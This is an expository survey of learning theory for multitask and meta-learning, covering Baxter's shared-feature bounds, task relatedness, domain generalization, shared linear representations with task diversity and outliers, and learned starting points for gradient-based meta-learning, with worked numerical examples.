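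Hanneke and Xu analyse a procedure that makes a shortlist of classifiers from each dataset and returns one that is on every shortlist. It does much better than pooling on problems like this one. It also comes within a factor of √(log T) of the oracle rate whenever one source has ρ = 1 and the rest have infinite exponents. They think it could be a starting point for an optimal procedure.

They also ask how many tasks it takes before matching the oracle becomes impossible. Known positive results cover up to a power of log n tasks, and known impossibility results start when the number of tasks is exponential in n. There may be a threshold in between that is polynomial in n, but they expect that finding it will first require knowing the best adaptive rate.

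## Character recognition: tasks drawn from a common family

In the newsletter problem, one rule was best for every user, but a system that reads printed Japanese has a separate yes-or-no task for each character, and a classifier that picks out one character is useless for picking out another. The tasks are still similar in that straightening, centring and rescaling an image helps with all of them. Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, built a theory on this kind of similarity. His learner looks for a hypothesis class, rather than a single classifier, that suits every task.

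### Learning the hypothesis class

Usually a person chooses the hypothesis class before training, for example by deciding which features to compute from an image. In Baxter's model, the learner receives a family of hypothesis classes and chooses one. In a neural network, each setting of the early layers is a feature map, and all the predictors that put a simple head on its features form one class.

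The learner draws T tasks from the environment, the distribution that generates tasks, and n examples of each. For every class H in the family, it finds the best-fitting predictor for each task and averages the T training errors, then it keeps the class with the lowest average. What it wants to be small is

R(H) = average over the environment of (lowest risk on the task that any h in H achieves).

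Baxter proved two guarantees, each of which holds with high probability if there are enough data:

- **Training tasks.** If the learner takes its T predictors from one class, their average risk over the T tasks is at most their average training error plus ε.
- **New tasks.** For every class H in the family, R(H) is at most the average training error of H plus ε.

The guarantee for training tasks requires enough examples of each task. The guarantee for new tasks also requires enough tasks, since features that work for five characters may work only for those five. Even then, it means only that the chosen class contains a good predictor for a typical new task. The learner still needs m examples to find that predictor, but m depends on the richness of the chosen class, not of the whole family.

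### Sharing the cost of the features

Let a be the number of examples a task needs when the right features are known, and b the extra number needed to find the features from one task alone. Baxter showed that when T tasks share the features, the number of examples needed per task is of order

a + b/T.

For a neural network, a is roughly the number of weights in one head, and b is the number of weights in the feature map. Examples of every task help to set the feature map, so the tasks split that cost between them. With a = 50 and b = 100,000, ignoring constants and the dependence on ε, the formula gives:

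| Tasks | Examples per task | Examples in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,050 | 100,050 |
| 10 | 10,050 | 100,500 |
| 100 | 1,050 | 105,000 |
| 1,000 | 150 | 150,000 |
| 10,000 | 60 | 600,000 |

A hundred tasks together need only 5 per cent more examples than one task alone, because b is much bigger than a. Baxter's earlier paper from the 1990s, *Learning Model Bias*, showed that the bound on examples per task can shrink by any factor from 1 to T. The bound hardly shrinks when most of the weights are in the heads, because the tasks are then nearly separate problems.

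The formula is close to the best possible for feature maps built from on-off units. Baxter proved that, up to constants and a logarithm, any algorithm given fewer than a + b/T examples per task fails on some set of T tasks.

A small experiment in *Learning Model Bias* shows why one task is not enough. The inputs were strings of ten bits containing between one and four ones, and in every task the label depended only on the number of ones. A network trained on 131 examples of a single task made no errors on that task, but its features did not separate strings with two, three and four ones, because the task gave them all the same label. A network trained on 13 tasks, with only 31 examples of each, learned features that separated all four kinds of string perfectly.

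The theory requires too many tasks. Its guarantee for new tasks needs a number of tasks of order b, which is 100,000 in the table's example. With the theorem's constants, reaching an ε of 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence requires at least 130,000 tasks and 6,400 examples of each, however simple the family. Baxter could not prove that so many tasks are necessary and suspected that the bound is loose. *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task* (Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues, 2023), a later paper on shared features, studies how many tasks are needed when each has very few examples.

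### Four hundred characters

Baxter and Bartlett (1997), in *The Canonical Distortion Measure in Feature Space and 1-NN Classification*, tried the idea on 90,918 images of 3,018 printed Japanese characters. They trained a network on 400 of the characters, with shared features and one head per character, and then used the features to measure the distance between images.

The distance Baxter and Bartlett sought between two images is the squared difference between their correct answers on each task, averaged over the environment of tasks, so two images are close if most tasks treat them alike. If every task is a linear function of the shared features, this is the ordinary squared distance between the images' lists of features after a linear change of coordinates. Baxter and Bartlett proved that, averaged over the tasks, no other distance gives a lower error for nearest-neighbour classification,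 which copies the label of the closest labelled image.

Nearest-neighbour classification with the learned distance misclassified 7.5 per cent of the test images over all 3,018 characters. The research group that supplied the images had achieved an error rate of 4.8 per cent on the same data, using carefully selected features and a hand-tailored nearest-neighbour method.

That result is better than the training labels would suggest. For images of any two characters outside the 400, the answer in all 400 training tasks is "no", so the network could fit the labels without telling the two apart. The features distinguished them anyway, presumably because the strokes that distinguish the 400 characters also distinguish most of the others.

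Baxter later described the other 2,600 or so characters as unseen, which is a slight overstatement, because their images were in the training set, labelled as none of the 400, and the nearest-neighbour step used labelled images of every character. The 7.5 per cent also includes the 400 training characters. Baxter and Bartlett gave no result for nearest neighbours on the raw pixels, so it is hard to know how much the learned features contributed. The feature map had several hundred thousand weights, and the theory would have required about as many tasks, but 400 were enough for a usable result.

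### What the environment leaves out

In Baxter's theory, tasks are in effect similar if one class of predictors in the family contains good predictors for most of them. The theory has no numerical measure of how alike two tasks are, and it assumes that new tasks come from the same environment as the old ones. In *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn*, an overview from the late 1990s, Baxter acknowledged that some guesswork remains. A learner that looks for a small set of features in an environment where no such set exists will end up with poor features.

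With enough examples, that failure shows up as a high error on the training tasks. But if the environment changes, as when a learner trained on printed characters has to read handwriting, nothing in the training data indicates the change.

The guarantees also cover only averages. If 50 tasks have an average risk of 0.02, one of them may have a risk of 1, with every prediction wrong, while the other 49 have no errors. For new tasks, if the lowest achievable risk averages 0.02, it can be 0.2 or more for at most a tenth of them, but we can't tell which ones from the average.

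### Tasks that are transformations of one another

Ben-David and Schuller (2003), in *Exploiting Task Relatedness for Multiple Task Learning*, objected that earlier work treated tasks as related if a particular learning algorithm gave similar results on them. They defined relatedness through the distributions that generate the examples. Given a set of transformations of the inputs, such as all shifts, two tasks are related if one of these transformations turns the first task's distribution of labeled examples into the second's. The learner is given the set, but not which transformation connects which tasks.

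Suppose 20 hospitals each take ten blood measurements per patient, and a patient counts as healthy if all ten are within their normal ranges. The instruments at each hospital add their own constant error to each measurement. At any one hospital, the healthy readings fill a ten-dimensional rectangle, described by ten side lengths and ten positions. Only the positions differ between hospitals.

The learner works in two stages:

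1. It puts rectangles that are shifts of one another into the same group, so that each group corresponds to one set of side lengths. For each group, it finds the best-fitting rectangle at every hospital and averages the training errors. It keeps the group with the lowest average.
2. At the hospital of interest, it picks the best-fitting rectangle in that group, using only that hospital's data.

A hospital working alone has to learn 20 numbers. Twenty hospitals together have to learn 10 side lengths and 200 positions, which is 210 numbers, or 10.5 each. This is Baxter's formula with a = 10 and b = 10. Since a and b are equal, adding more hospitals can never cut the count per hospital by more than half.

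This bound improves on Baxter's guarantee because it holds for each task, not just for the average. If a rectangle has a risk of 0.03 at one hospital, its shifted copy has the same risk at another, because the patients' readings and their labels have shifted with it. The lowest risk within a group is therefore the same at every hospital and equals the average across hospitals, so a bound on the average is also a bound for each hospital. The journal version, *A Notion of Task Relatedness Yielding Provable Multiple-Task Learning Guarantees* (Ben-David and Borbely, 2008), gives conditions under which this approach needs fewer examples than learning each task separately.

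All of this depends on choosing the right set of transformations. If some instruments also stretch the readings, the side lengths differ between hospitals and the guarantee for shifts no longer applies. Adding every possible stretch to the set doesn't help, because any rectangle can then be turned into any other. All rectangles fall into one group, so the first stage learns nothing and each hospital again has to learn 20 numbers.

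The definition also requires every hospital to have the same mix of patients, since the whole distribution has to shift. For plain shifts, this condition is so strong that the two-stage method doesn't use all the information it provides. The average readings at two hospitals would differ by exactly the shift between them, so a learner could estimate the shift from unlabelled readings, correct for it, and pool all the labels.

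Baxter's character recognition example falls outside Ben-David and Schuller's definition of related tasks. The same character printed in different places on the page gives related tasks, but no shift or rescaling turns one character into a different one. Ben-David and Schuller say that their framework covers only part of multitask learning.

### How many domains are enough

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, instead leave the relation between tasks unspecified. For example, a learner might see labelled data from a sample of hospitals and have to produce one classifier that works at nearly all hospitals, including new ones, with no further training. They assume only that some classifier in the hypothesis class does reasonably well everywhere. That classifier might have an error just below 0.2 at every hospital, while the learner aims for an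 error of at most 0.3.

The number of hospitals the learner needs depends on a quantity called the domain shattering dimension. It resembles the VC dimension, with hospitals in place of inputs. A set of hospitals is shattered if, however we divide it into two groups, some classifier in the class has an error below 0.2 at every hospital in one group and above 0.3 at every hospital in the other. The dimension D is the size of the largest shattered set. The general definition replaces 0.2 and 0.3 with τ − α and τ, where τ is the target error and α is a margin.

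The learner estimates each classifier's error at each sampled hospital and picks the classifier whose worst error is lowest. Pooling the data could instead favour a classifier with a higher worst error. For example, if one classifier has an error of 0.3 at every hospital and another has 0 at half of them and 0.5 at the rest, pooling favours the second because its average error is 0.25. With T sampled hospitals, the share of all hospitals at which the chosen classifier misses the target is at most of order D/T, up to logarithmic factors. Dwork and colleagues proved a nearly matching lower bound, although the bound uses a slightly stricter target and sometimes adds a few domains to the family.

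Similarity between hospitals matters because it limits D. If no classifier's error differs by more than 0.1 between any two hospitals, then no classifier can have an error below 0.2 at one and above 0.3 at another. No pair of hospitals is therefore shattered, and D is at most 1. If the hospitals fall into N clusters that each meet this condition, D is at most N. The hospitals may differ in other ways, as long as the differences don't affect which classifiers do well.

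Without any similarity between domains, D is still at most of order V·log(1/α), where V is the VC dimension of the hypothesis class, and some families of domains reach this bound. A finite VC dimension is therefore enough to generalise to new domains, provided that one classifier does well on all of them. This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem for multitask learning because that theorem concerns tasks with only a few examples each, while here the learner has enough labelled data from each sampled hospital to estimate every classifier's error there.

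Like the VC dimension, D is generally hard to compute. The limit based on V is easier to work out, but it is the same whether the hospitals are nearly identical or have little in common, so it can't show whether data from ten hospitals is enough. Testing the classifier on hospitals kept out of training is more informative. If it meets the target at all of 30 such hospitals, chosen at random, then with 95 per cent confidence it misses the target at fewer than a tenth of hospitals, whatever D is.

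## Linear regression tasks that share a low-dimensional representation

Baxter's formula for the number of examples per task, a + b/T, applies to almost any kind of shared features, but its constants are very large. Theory gives much sharper bounds when the features and the heads are both linear.

Suppose a hospital takes 100 blood measurements from each patient and wants to predict many outcomes from them, such as length of stay or blood pressure a month later. Each outcome is a separate regression task. Perhaps only five quantities matter, such as inflammation and kidney function, and each is a weighted sum of the measurements. Every outcome is then a different combination of the same five sums.

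In general, the label in task t is y = β_t · x + noise, with coefficient vector β_t = B·w_t. The shared representation is B, a matrix with d rows and k columns that is the same for every task, and the head is w_t, a vector of k numbers. All T coefficient vectors therefore lie in one k-dimensional subspace, which the learner does not know. The tasks are similar if k is small compared with d. Their coefficient vectors need not be close together, as they must be in theories of meta-learning where the learner looks for a good starting point. If inflammation raises one outcome and lowers another, the vectors for those two tasks may point in opposite directions, but both help the learner locate the subspace.

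For simplicity, suppose the noise has variance 1 and the inputs are uncorrelated, each with variance 1. The excess risk of a predictor is then the squared distance between its coefficient vector and the true one. Least squares on m examples of one task has an excess risk of about d/m. If the learner knows the subspace, it has to fit only the k numbers in the head, and the excess risk is about k/m. With d = 100, k = 5 and 1,000 examples, knowing the subspace reduces the excess risk from about 0.1 to about 0.005. Fifty examples are too few to determine all 100 coefficients, but a learner that knows the subspace can use them to fit the five numbers in the head with an excess risk of about 0.1.

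The learner has to estimate the subspace from the other tasks. The subspace has k(d − k) parameters, which is 475 here, and each task's head adds five. A hundred tasks therefore have 975 unknown parameters in total, compared with 10,000 if the learner treats them separately.

### Counting tasks or counting examples

Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, proved guarantees for a wide range of representations and heads, linear or not. Like Baxter, they choose the representation with the lowest average training loss. They compare the result with the best available representation, without assuming that any representation suits the tasks. Averaged over the training tasks, the excess risk from learning the representation typically shrinks like 1/√(nT), where nT is the total number of training examples across all tasks.

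For new tasks from the same environment, that term shrinks only like 1/√T as tasks are added, and more examples of the same tasks do not reduce it. The bound also has a term for chance variation in the sample, √(8 ln(4/δ)/T), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. With 100 tasks and 95 per cent confidence, this second term is 0.59, on a scale where the largest possible loss is 1. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 3,500 tasks.

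Some dependence on T is unavoidable if the only assumption is that tasks are random draws. Suppose each draw has probability 1/T of being a task that needs a feature the other tasks don't use. A learner that draws T tasks will see none that need the feature about 37 per cent of the time. In that case it cannot learn the feature from any number of examples of the other tasks, and its average risk over new tasks stays of order 1/T.

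Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, got past this limit by placing conditions on the tasks themselves. Their learner fits B and all the training heads together by least squares, keeps B, and fits a new head on the m examples of the new task. Without constants and logarithms, the excess risk on the new task is at most

dk/(nT) + k/m.

The first term is the cost of learning the subspace, and it falls with the total number of training examples. With 100 training tasks of 1,000 examples each and 50 examples of the new task, the bound is 0.005 + 0.1. The guarantee has four main conditions:

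- The inputs have no heavy tails, and the training inputs vary in every direction in which the new task's inputs vary. If they vary only c times as much, the first term grows by a factor of 1/c.
- The training heads cover all k directions about equally.
- The new task's head is random and does not favour any direction.
- Each training task has well over d examples.

The last condition means that each training task has enough examples to be learned on its own. The guarantee is about the benefit to the new task, which has too few. If the new task is fixed rather than random, the bound becomes k²d/(nT) + k²/n + k/m, or 0.15 in the same example. The middle term shrinks only with more examples per training task.

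### Why the training tasks must be diverse

Suppose the two shared features are inflammation and kidney function. Every training outcome depends only on inflammation, and the new outcome depends only on kidney function. The training data contain no information about how to combine the measurements into kidney function. A learner that estimates two directions will find the first and pick the second more or less at random from the 99 remaining dimensions, so the second captures about 1 per cent of the new task's signal on average. If the new task's coefficient vector has length 1, the excess risk stays near 0.99 however much training data there is. With a few hundred examples from the new task, learning from those alone would work better than transfer.

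If the training tasks use a direction only a little, the damage is limited, and a short argument gives its size.

1. Let e be the average excess risk that the learned features cause on the training tasks, even with the best possible heads.
2. For each direction in the true subspace, average the squared components of the training coefficient vectors along it. Let λ be the smallest of these averages.
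3. If the learned features miss a share s of the squared length of some direction, the training tasks lose at least λ·s on average. So s is at most e/λ.
4. A new task whose coefficient vector has length 1 therefore loses at most e/λ.

If e is 0.001, the new task loses at most 0.005 when λ is 0.2, but could lose up to 0.1 when λ is 0.01. When the training vectors all have length 1, the averages along k perpendicular directions add up to 1, so λ is at most 1/k.

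Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, turned this ratio into a definition of task diversity for general features, heads and losses. Take any wrong representation and refit the heads as well as possible. Its extra loss has an average over the training tasks and a worst case over the new tasks of interest. The training tasks are (ν, ε)-diverse if, for every wrong representation,

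worst extra loss on a new task ≤ (average extra loss on the training tasks)/ν + ε.

When ε = 0, the excess risk on a new task is, without constants and logarithms, at most

(1/ν) · √((C_h + T·C_f)/(nT)) + √(C_f/m),

where C_h and C_f measure the complexity of the features and the heads. Low diversity multiplies the error carried over from training, but it does not affect the cost of fitting the new head. The theorem assumes that the inputs have the same distribution in every task and that the learner's classes contain the true features and heads. Part of the first term, √(C_f/n)/ν, does not shrink as tasks are added. This guarantee therefore needs many examples per task, while the one from Maurer and colleagues needs many tasks.

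### Finding the subspace from tiny tasks

A learner can sometimes find the subspace even when no single task has enough data to estimate its own coefficients. In *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations*, Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan (2020) multiply the matrix x·xᵀ by the squared label y² for each training example. They then average these matrices over all the examples and use the k leading eigenvectors to estimate the subspace.

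This works because a label far from zero usually means that the input lies far out along the coefficient vector. Weighting by the squared label therefore gives the inputs more variance inside the subspace than outside it. For one task with a coefficient vector of length 1, the weighted variance is 4 along that vector and 2 in every other direction. With many such vectors spread evenly over five directions, it is 2.4 inside the subspace and 2 outside, and this smaller difference means that finding the subspace takes more data. The calculation doesn't use task labels for the examples, but it relies on the inputs being Gaussian.

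With well-spread tasks, the excess risk on a new task is about dk²/(nT) + k/m. Tripuraneni and colleagues also proved that no method can be guaranteed to estimate the subspace with a squared error below about dk/(nT), or below 1/(ν·nT), where ν is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of w_t·w_tᵀ. The second limit grows as ν shrinks, so every method needs diverse tasks.

The comparison with d/m shows that this kind of transfer helps when the training data outnumber the new task's data by a factor of more than about k², whatever the input dimension. For k = 5, that factor is 25. In one simulation with d = 100 and k = 5, each training task had five examples and the new task had 2,500. Regression on the learned features did much worse than regression on the new task alone. By the rule of thumb, it would have taken about 12,500 training tasks for the two to perform equally well. In another simulation,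 where the new task and each training task had 25 examples, the learned features clearly helped. With the number of training tasks fixed at 20, adding examples to each also reduced the error on the new task, as the bound in terms of nT predicts.

### The weakest direction sets the rate

Cai, Chakraborty and Kpotufe (2026), in *The Geometry of Multitask Learning*, worked out how much a poorly covered direction costs. They summarise the tasks in the task covariance,

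Σ = (1/T) · (β_1·β_1ᵀ + … + β_T·β_Tᵀ).

Its nonzero eigenvalues, λ_1 ≥ … ≥ λ_k, measure how strongly the tasks use each direction of the subspace. The smallest, λ_k, is the λ of the four-step argument. The error in the subspace is sin Θ, the sine of the largest angle between the estimated subspace and the true one. It is 0 when the two coincide and 1 when the estimate completely misses some direction of the true subspace. For Gaussian inputs and a coefficient vector of bounded length, the excess risk on a new task is at most of order k/m + sin²Θ.

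The best earlier upper bound that they cite for general task covariances is, up to constants,

√(λ_1·d/(λ_k²·nT)) + √(d/(λ_k²·n²T)).

Their new one is

√(d/(λ_k·nT)) + √(d/(λ_k²·n²T)).

Both have a maximum of 1. The first term no longer contains λ_1 and is smaller by a factor of √(λ_1/λ_k), so strengthening a direction that the tasks already cover well doesn't worsen the new bound.

The two terms of the new bound are equal when λ_k = 1/n, which is about the variance that remains in each coordinate after estimating a coefficient vector from n examples. When λ_k is above 1/n, the signal in the weakest direction is stronger than this noise, and sin Θ grows like 1/√λ_k as the signal weakens. Below 1/n, random patterns in the noise can look like a shared direction, and sin Θ grows faster, like 1/λ_k.

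In their main example, all tasks but one have the same coefficient vector, of length 1, and the remaining task has a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. Then k = 2, λ_1 = 1 − 1/T and λ_2 = 1/T. With d = 100, T = 100 and n = 10,000, the first term of the old bound is about √(dT/n) = 1, so the bound is useless. In the new bound it is √(d/n) = 0.1. The two bounds, ignoring constants, change with the number of tasks as follows:

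| Tasks | Old bound on sin Θ | New bound on sin Θ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 |

The value of 0.1 is expected because only one task contains information about the rare direction, and learning that task from its own 10,000 examples gives a squared error of d/n = 0.01, which is 0.1 squared. A new task that depends on the rare direction would have an excess risk of about 0.01 + 2/m with transfer and 100/m without it. Transfer therefore reduces the risk until the new task has nearly 10,000 examples.

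Comparing only these two bounds exaggerates the advance when there are few tasks. A joint least-squares fit has an average error on the training tasks of about k(d + T)/(nT), ignoring constants and logarithms. Dividing this error by λ_2, as in the four-step argument, gives a useful sin Θ of about 0.2 at T = 100. At 10,000 tasks, that argument gives no useful bound, while the new bound is still 0.20.

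The bottom rows of the table also overstate the difficulty of this example. With 10,000 examples per task, the odd task's estimated coefficient vector stands out, so a learner could look for it directly. The matching lower bound concerns the hardest set of tasks with a given λ_k, such as one where every task uses the weak direction slightly. For linear regression, the lower bound requires n to be at least of order d and k to be at least of order log T. The upper bound does not need the condition on k.

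Simulations by Cai and colleagues agree with the new rate. With one odd task, d = 20 and n = 400, the measured error followed the new formula more closely than the old one as the number of tasks grew. Cai and colleagues scaled both curves to match the first measurement, so the comparison tests the shape of the formulas but not their constants. In a second simulation, they varied λ_k and fitted the slope of the error on logarithmic scales. The slope was −0.91 below the change of regime and −0.54 above it, where the theory predicts −1 and −0.5.

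### Why the estimates need whitening

The natural way to find the subspace is to run least squares on each task, stack the T estimated coefficient vectors, and take the k directions in which they are largest overall. This can fail when the inputs are correlated, however many tasks there are, because the estimation errors are then larger in some directions than in others. The errors average to zero across tasks but their squares do not, so they bias the estimated subspace towards the directions where they are largest.

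Cai and colleagues give an example with two inputs, where every coefficient vector lies along the first axis and is as long as the typical noise in one coordinate. If the noise in the two coordinates has a correlation of 0.5, then even with infinitely many tasks the estimated direction is 22.5 degrees from the true one, which gives a sin Θ of 0.38.

Whitening rescales the estimates so that the average noise is equal in all directions. The learner averages the inverse covariance matrices of the tasks' inputs to get a matrix S, then multiplies each estimated vector by S^(−1/2). Equal noise adds the same amount to every eigenvalue, so it doesn't change the leading directions. The learner finds these directions and multiplies them by S^(1/2) to return to the original coordinates. In a simulation with correlated inputs and up to 204,800 tasks, sin Θ levelled off at about 0.20 without whitening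 and fell to 0.005 with it.

This method achieves the new rate, but it needs at least as many examples per task as there are inputs. So it cannot replace the weighted average of Tripuraneni and colleagues when each task has only five examples.

### Fitting the features and heads together

People usually train features and heads jointly by gradient descent. Du and colleagues assume that the learner finds the best joint fit, but don't show how to find it in the low-dimensional case. The problem is not convex, because the features and heads multiply each other. For example, reversing the sign of both B and the heads leaves every prediction unchanged, but averaging these two equally good solutions gives a model that predicts 0 for everything.

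Tripuraneni and colleagues showed that, with enough data, every local minimum within a certain region is close to the true subspace. This suggests that gradient descent will work but does not fully guarantee it. *Near-optimal and Efficient First-Order Algorithm for Multi-Task Learning* (Ding, Du and Fang, 2026) gives a full guarantee for a two-phase version of gradient descent. The first phase runs plain gradient descent from a random start until the solution is near the best fit. The second adds a penalty term and refines the solution. The number of steps grows at most logarithmically, and no step needs a computationally intensive matrix decomposition.

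The average squared error over the training tasks is about dk/(nT), which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. Earlier guarantees for joint fitting were worse by a factor of k. With d = 100, k = 5, T = 50 tasks and n = 1,000 examples per task, the new rate is 0.01, the earlier one is 0.05, and learning each task separately gives 0.1.

The guarantee assumes that d is greater than T, which makes the k/n term for fitting the heads smaller than dk/(nT). It also assumes that the tasks use the strongest and weakest directions to a similar degree. When all tasks but one point the same way, λ_1/λ_2 is T − 1, so the guarantee does not cover large collections of such tasks.

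### Similar subspaces and outlier tasks

Few real collections of tasks share a subspace exactly. Tian, Gu and Feng (2023), in *Learning from Similar Linear Representations*, allow each task its own subspace within sin Θ distance h of a central one. A fraction ε of the tasks may be outliers with arbitrary data, and the learner does not know which.

They propose two methods. The spectral method extracts a common subspace from separate estimates of the tasks. The other fits the tasks jointly, with a penalty for moving away from a common subspace. For the spectral method, the distance between the estimated and true coefficient vectors of any task that isn't an outlier is, up to constants and logarithms, at most the smaller of

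√(dk/(nT)) + √(k/n) + h + √(εk) and √(d/n).

The second quantity is the error from learning the task alone. Both methods therefore match single-task learning in the worst case, up to constant and logarithmic factors, without knowing h. Once n exceeds d/h², the bound gives no advantage over single-task learning, because the difference between subspaces is larger than the error from learning with the task's own data. With d = 100 and h = 0.1, this threshold is 10,000 examples per task.

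The two methods handle outliers differently. With d = 1,000, k = 5, 1,000 tasks and 10,000 examples of each, learning a task alone gives an error of 0.316. The bounds on the same scale, ignoring constants and logarithms, are:

| Distance h | Share of outliers | Spectral method | Penalised fit | Lower bound for any method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.100 | 0.045 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.145 | 0.316 | 0.145 |
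| 0 | 1% | 0.268 | 0.135 | 0.045 |
| 0 | 5% | 0.316 | 0.277 | 0.047 |

The spectral method is optimal when there are no outlier tasks, but it loses most of its guaranteed benefit when 1 per cent of tasks are outliers. Outliers weaken the guarantee for the penalised fit less, but differences between subspaces weaken it more. When there are outliers, the upper bounds for both methods are well above the lower bound, so better methods may exist.

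As Cai and colleagues point out, these rates require the tasks to be well spread over the subspace. This condition excludes their own example, in which one task points in a different direction from the rest. In their model, that task is the only evidence of a second feature, so the learner should use it. But a corrupted task, which the learner should ignore, could produce exactly the same data. With only one task pointing in that direction, the learner can't tell from the training data whether the feature is real. A second task pointing the same way would be some evidence that it is, unless both had been corrupted in the same way.

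The learner may also not know the dimension k. Cai and colleagues treat it as given, while Tian and colleagues also provide a way to estimate it by discarding directions with a weak signal, which is risky when one of those directions is real.

### What carries over to neural networks

Pooling still helps in theory when the early layers of a neural network supply the features. Du and colleagues extended their bound to nonlinear features with k outputs by replacing dk with a measure of the features' complexity. This version assumes that every task has the same distribution of inputs, which is reasonable when each task is to detect a particular object in the same kind of photograph. It also assumes that training finds the best possible fit.

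Du and colleagues also proved a similar result for networks with one wide hidden layer, where a penalty on large weights replaces the requirement that the number of feature outputs, k, be small. The bound shrinks more slowly, like 1/√(nT) + 1/√m, and the new task must come from a distribution that matches the training tasks. The known guarantee that gradient descent finds the best fit may require an exponentially wide network.

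For deep networks, the numbers in the bounds are of little practical use. The bound of Tripuraneni and colleagues multiplies together the limits on the size of the weights in every layer. For a network with ten layers, a limit of 2 in each, and five features, the first term falls to 1 only after nearly 7 trillion training examples, even without the constants and logarithms. This assumes inputs of length at most 1 and tasks spread as evenly as possible. Tripuraneni and colleagues expect that better proofs could partly reduce these numbers.

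The need for diversity carries over too, but it is harder to check. In linear regression with more examples than inputs, a learner can estimate the task covariance from the separate fits and see whether some direction is weak. For a network, ν is defined in terms of the true features, which nobody knows, and every possible alternative to them. When the heads are curves instead of weighted sums, diversity may not reduce to an eigenvalue. Tripuraneni and colleagues study a case where all tasks share one weighted sum and each applies a different increasing curve to it. They can guarantee only that ν is at least 1/T, and they require the new task's curve to be close to a mixture of the training curves.

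The sharp rate in terms of λ_k has so far been extended to nonlinear labels but not to nonlinear features, which remain an open problem. Cai and colleagues proved it for binary labels whose probability depends on a weighted sum of Gaussian inputs. They also proved it, up to logarithmic factors, for numerical labels that are a nonlinear function of such a sum plus noise.

All of these guarantees for new tasks also assume that the learned features stay fixed, while in practice people often fine-tune the whole network. Fine-tuning can add a feature that no training task used, so a missing direction doesn't necessarily lead to a poor result. But the new task then has to supply the data to learn that feature, which sharing was meant to avoid.

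## Tasks whose solutions lie close together: meta-learning a starting point

Gradient-based meta-learning relies on every task's best parameters lying near a common point. Sharing a subspace does not guarantee this, because solutions in the same subspace can still be far apart. A learner that starts from the common point needs to adjust its parameters only slightly for each new task, so a few examples may be enough.

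The idea became popular with MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), a 2017 method that looks for a starting vector of parameters, φ, from which one or a few gradient steps on a handful of examples give a good predictor for a new task. Reptile, a simpler method from 2018, runs gradient descent on one task at a time and then moves φ part of the way towards the result. People use both to train deep networks, but the guarantees for learning a starting point assume convex losses, as in linear or logistic regression.

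### From the size of the parameter space to the spread of the solutions

Khodak, Balcan and Talwalkar (2019) worked out how much a good starting point can help in *Adaptive Gradient-Based Meta-Learning Methods*. Their learner sees the m examples of a task one at a time and chooses a parameter vector before seeing each one. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of θ*, the best single vector for that task in hindsight. If the loss changes by at most G per unit of distance in parameter space, the guarantee follows in five steps.

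1. A gradient step of size η changes the squared distance to θ* by −2η g·(θ − θ*) + η²|g|², where g is the gradient at the current vector θ.
2. Because the loss is convex, the excess loss at θ is at most g·(θ − θ*).
3. Adding this up over m examples cancels all the intermediate distances, so the regret is at most |θ* − φ|²/(2η) + ηG²m/2.
4. Now average over T tasks. Only the first term depends on the start, and it is smallest when φ is the mean of the tasks' best vectors. Let V² be the average squared distance from that mean. The average regret is then at most V²/(2η) + ηG²m/2.
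5. The step size η = V/(G√m) makes the two terms equal, and the bound becomes GV√m.

V is the measure of similarity here, and has nothing to do with the VC dimension. A learner that handles each task separately knows only that θ* is within some distance D of its start, so the same argument gives it GD√m. (Khodak and colleagues use a version of step 3 with a larger constant.)

With D = 10, V = 1, G = 1 and 25 examples per task, the bound falls from 50 to 5, or from 2 to 0.2 per example. The bound per example shrinks like 1/√m, so a learner without the common start would need 100 times as many examples for the same guarantee. Both figures are upper limits, and a learner without the common start would do better than its bound if it happened to start near the centre.

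Starting at the centre gives only about half of the gain. A learner that starts there but keeps the step size suited to D = 10, which is 2, has a bound of 25.25. The rest of the gain comes from cutting the step size to 0.2, but small steps work badly on an unusual task. Suppose the parameter is a single number, the start is 0 and the loss is |θ − 10|. In 25 steps of 0.2, the learner gets only halfway to the solution, with a total loss of 190. With steps of 2, it would have reached the solution after five examples, with a total loss of 30. V can be small even when some tasks are this unusual, because it is an average. If 99 tasks in 100 have their solution at 0 and one has it at 10, V is still about 1.

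### Learning the start and the step size

Neither the centre nor V is known in advance. After each task, the learner finds that task's best vector and moves the start to the average of all those found so far. The loss from a start is quadratic in its distance from the next task's best vector, so this running average is nearly as good as the true centre. Its total extra loss grows only like log T, so the extra loss per task goes to zero.

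The step size depends on one unknown number, V, and each finished task shows what any guess at V would have cost. The learner averages over all possible guesses, giving exponentially more weight to those that would have done well. Khodak and colleagues proved that the average regret is then at most of order

(V + min{(1 + 1/V)/√T, 1/T^(1/4)}) · √m,

up to logarithms and with G and D held fixed. At V = 1, ignoring constants, the price of not knowing the centre or V is 0.2 after 100 tasks and 0.02 after 10,000.

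*Provable Guarantees for Gradient-Based Meta-Learning* (2019), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, used the largest distance between any two solutions, D*, in place of V. D* is sensitive to outliers: if 99 solutions are at 0 and one is at 10, D* is 10 and the theory guarantees no gain. The paper also shows that if the solutions are known only to lie in a ball of diameter D*, no learner can guarantee an average regret below GD*√m/4. More elaborate methods can therefore improve on this one only by a constant factor unless the tasks have further structure.

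Even a learner that simply starts each task at the solution of the previous one comes within a constant factor. If the tasks are independent draws, the expected squared distance is 2V² instead of V², so the bound rises by a factor of √2. The three researchers compared this rule with averaging on 812 tasks, each of which was to decide which of four Wikipedia pages a sentence came from. Averaging did much better when each task had few examples. With the larger of two training sets, the solutions all fitted inside a region of radius 0.32, in a parameter space of radius 1. By this measure the real tasks were similar, but the gain implied by the bound was only about threefold.

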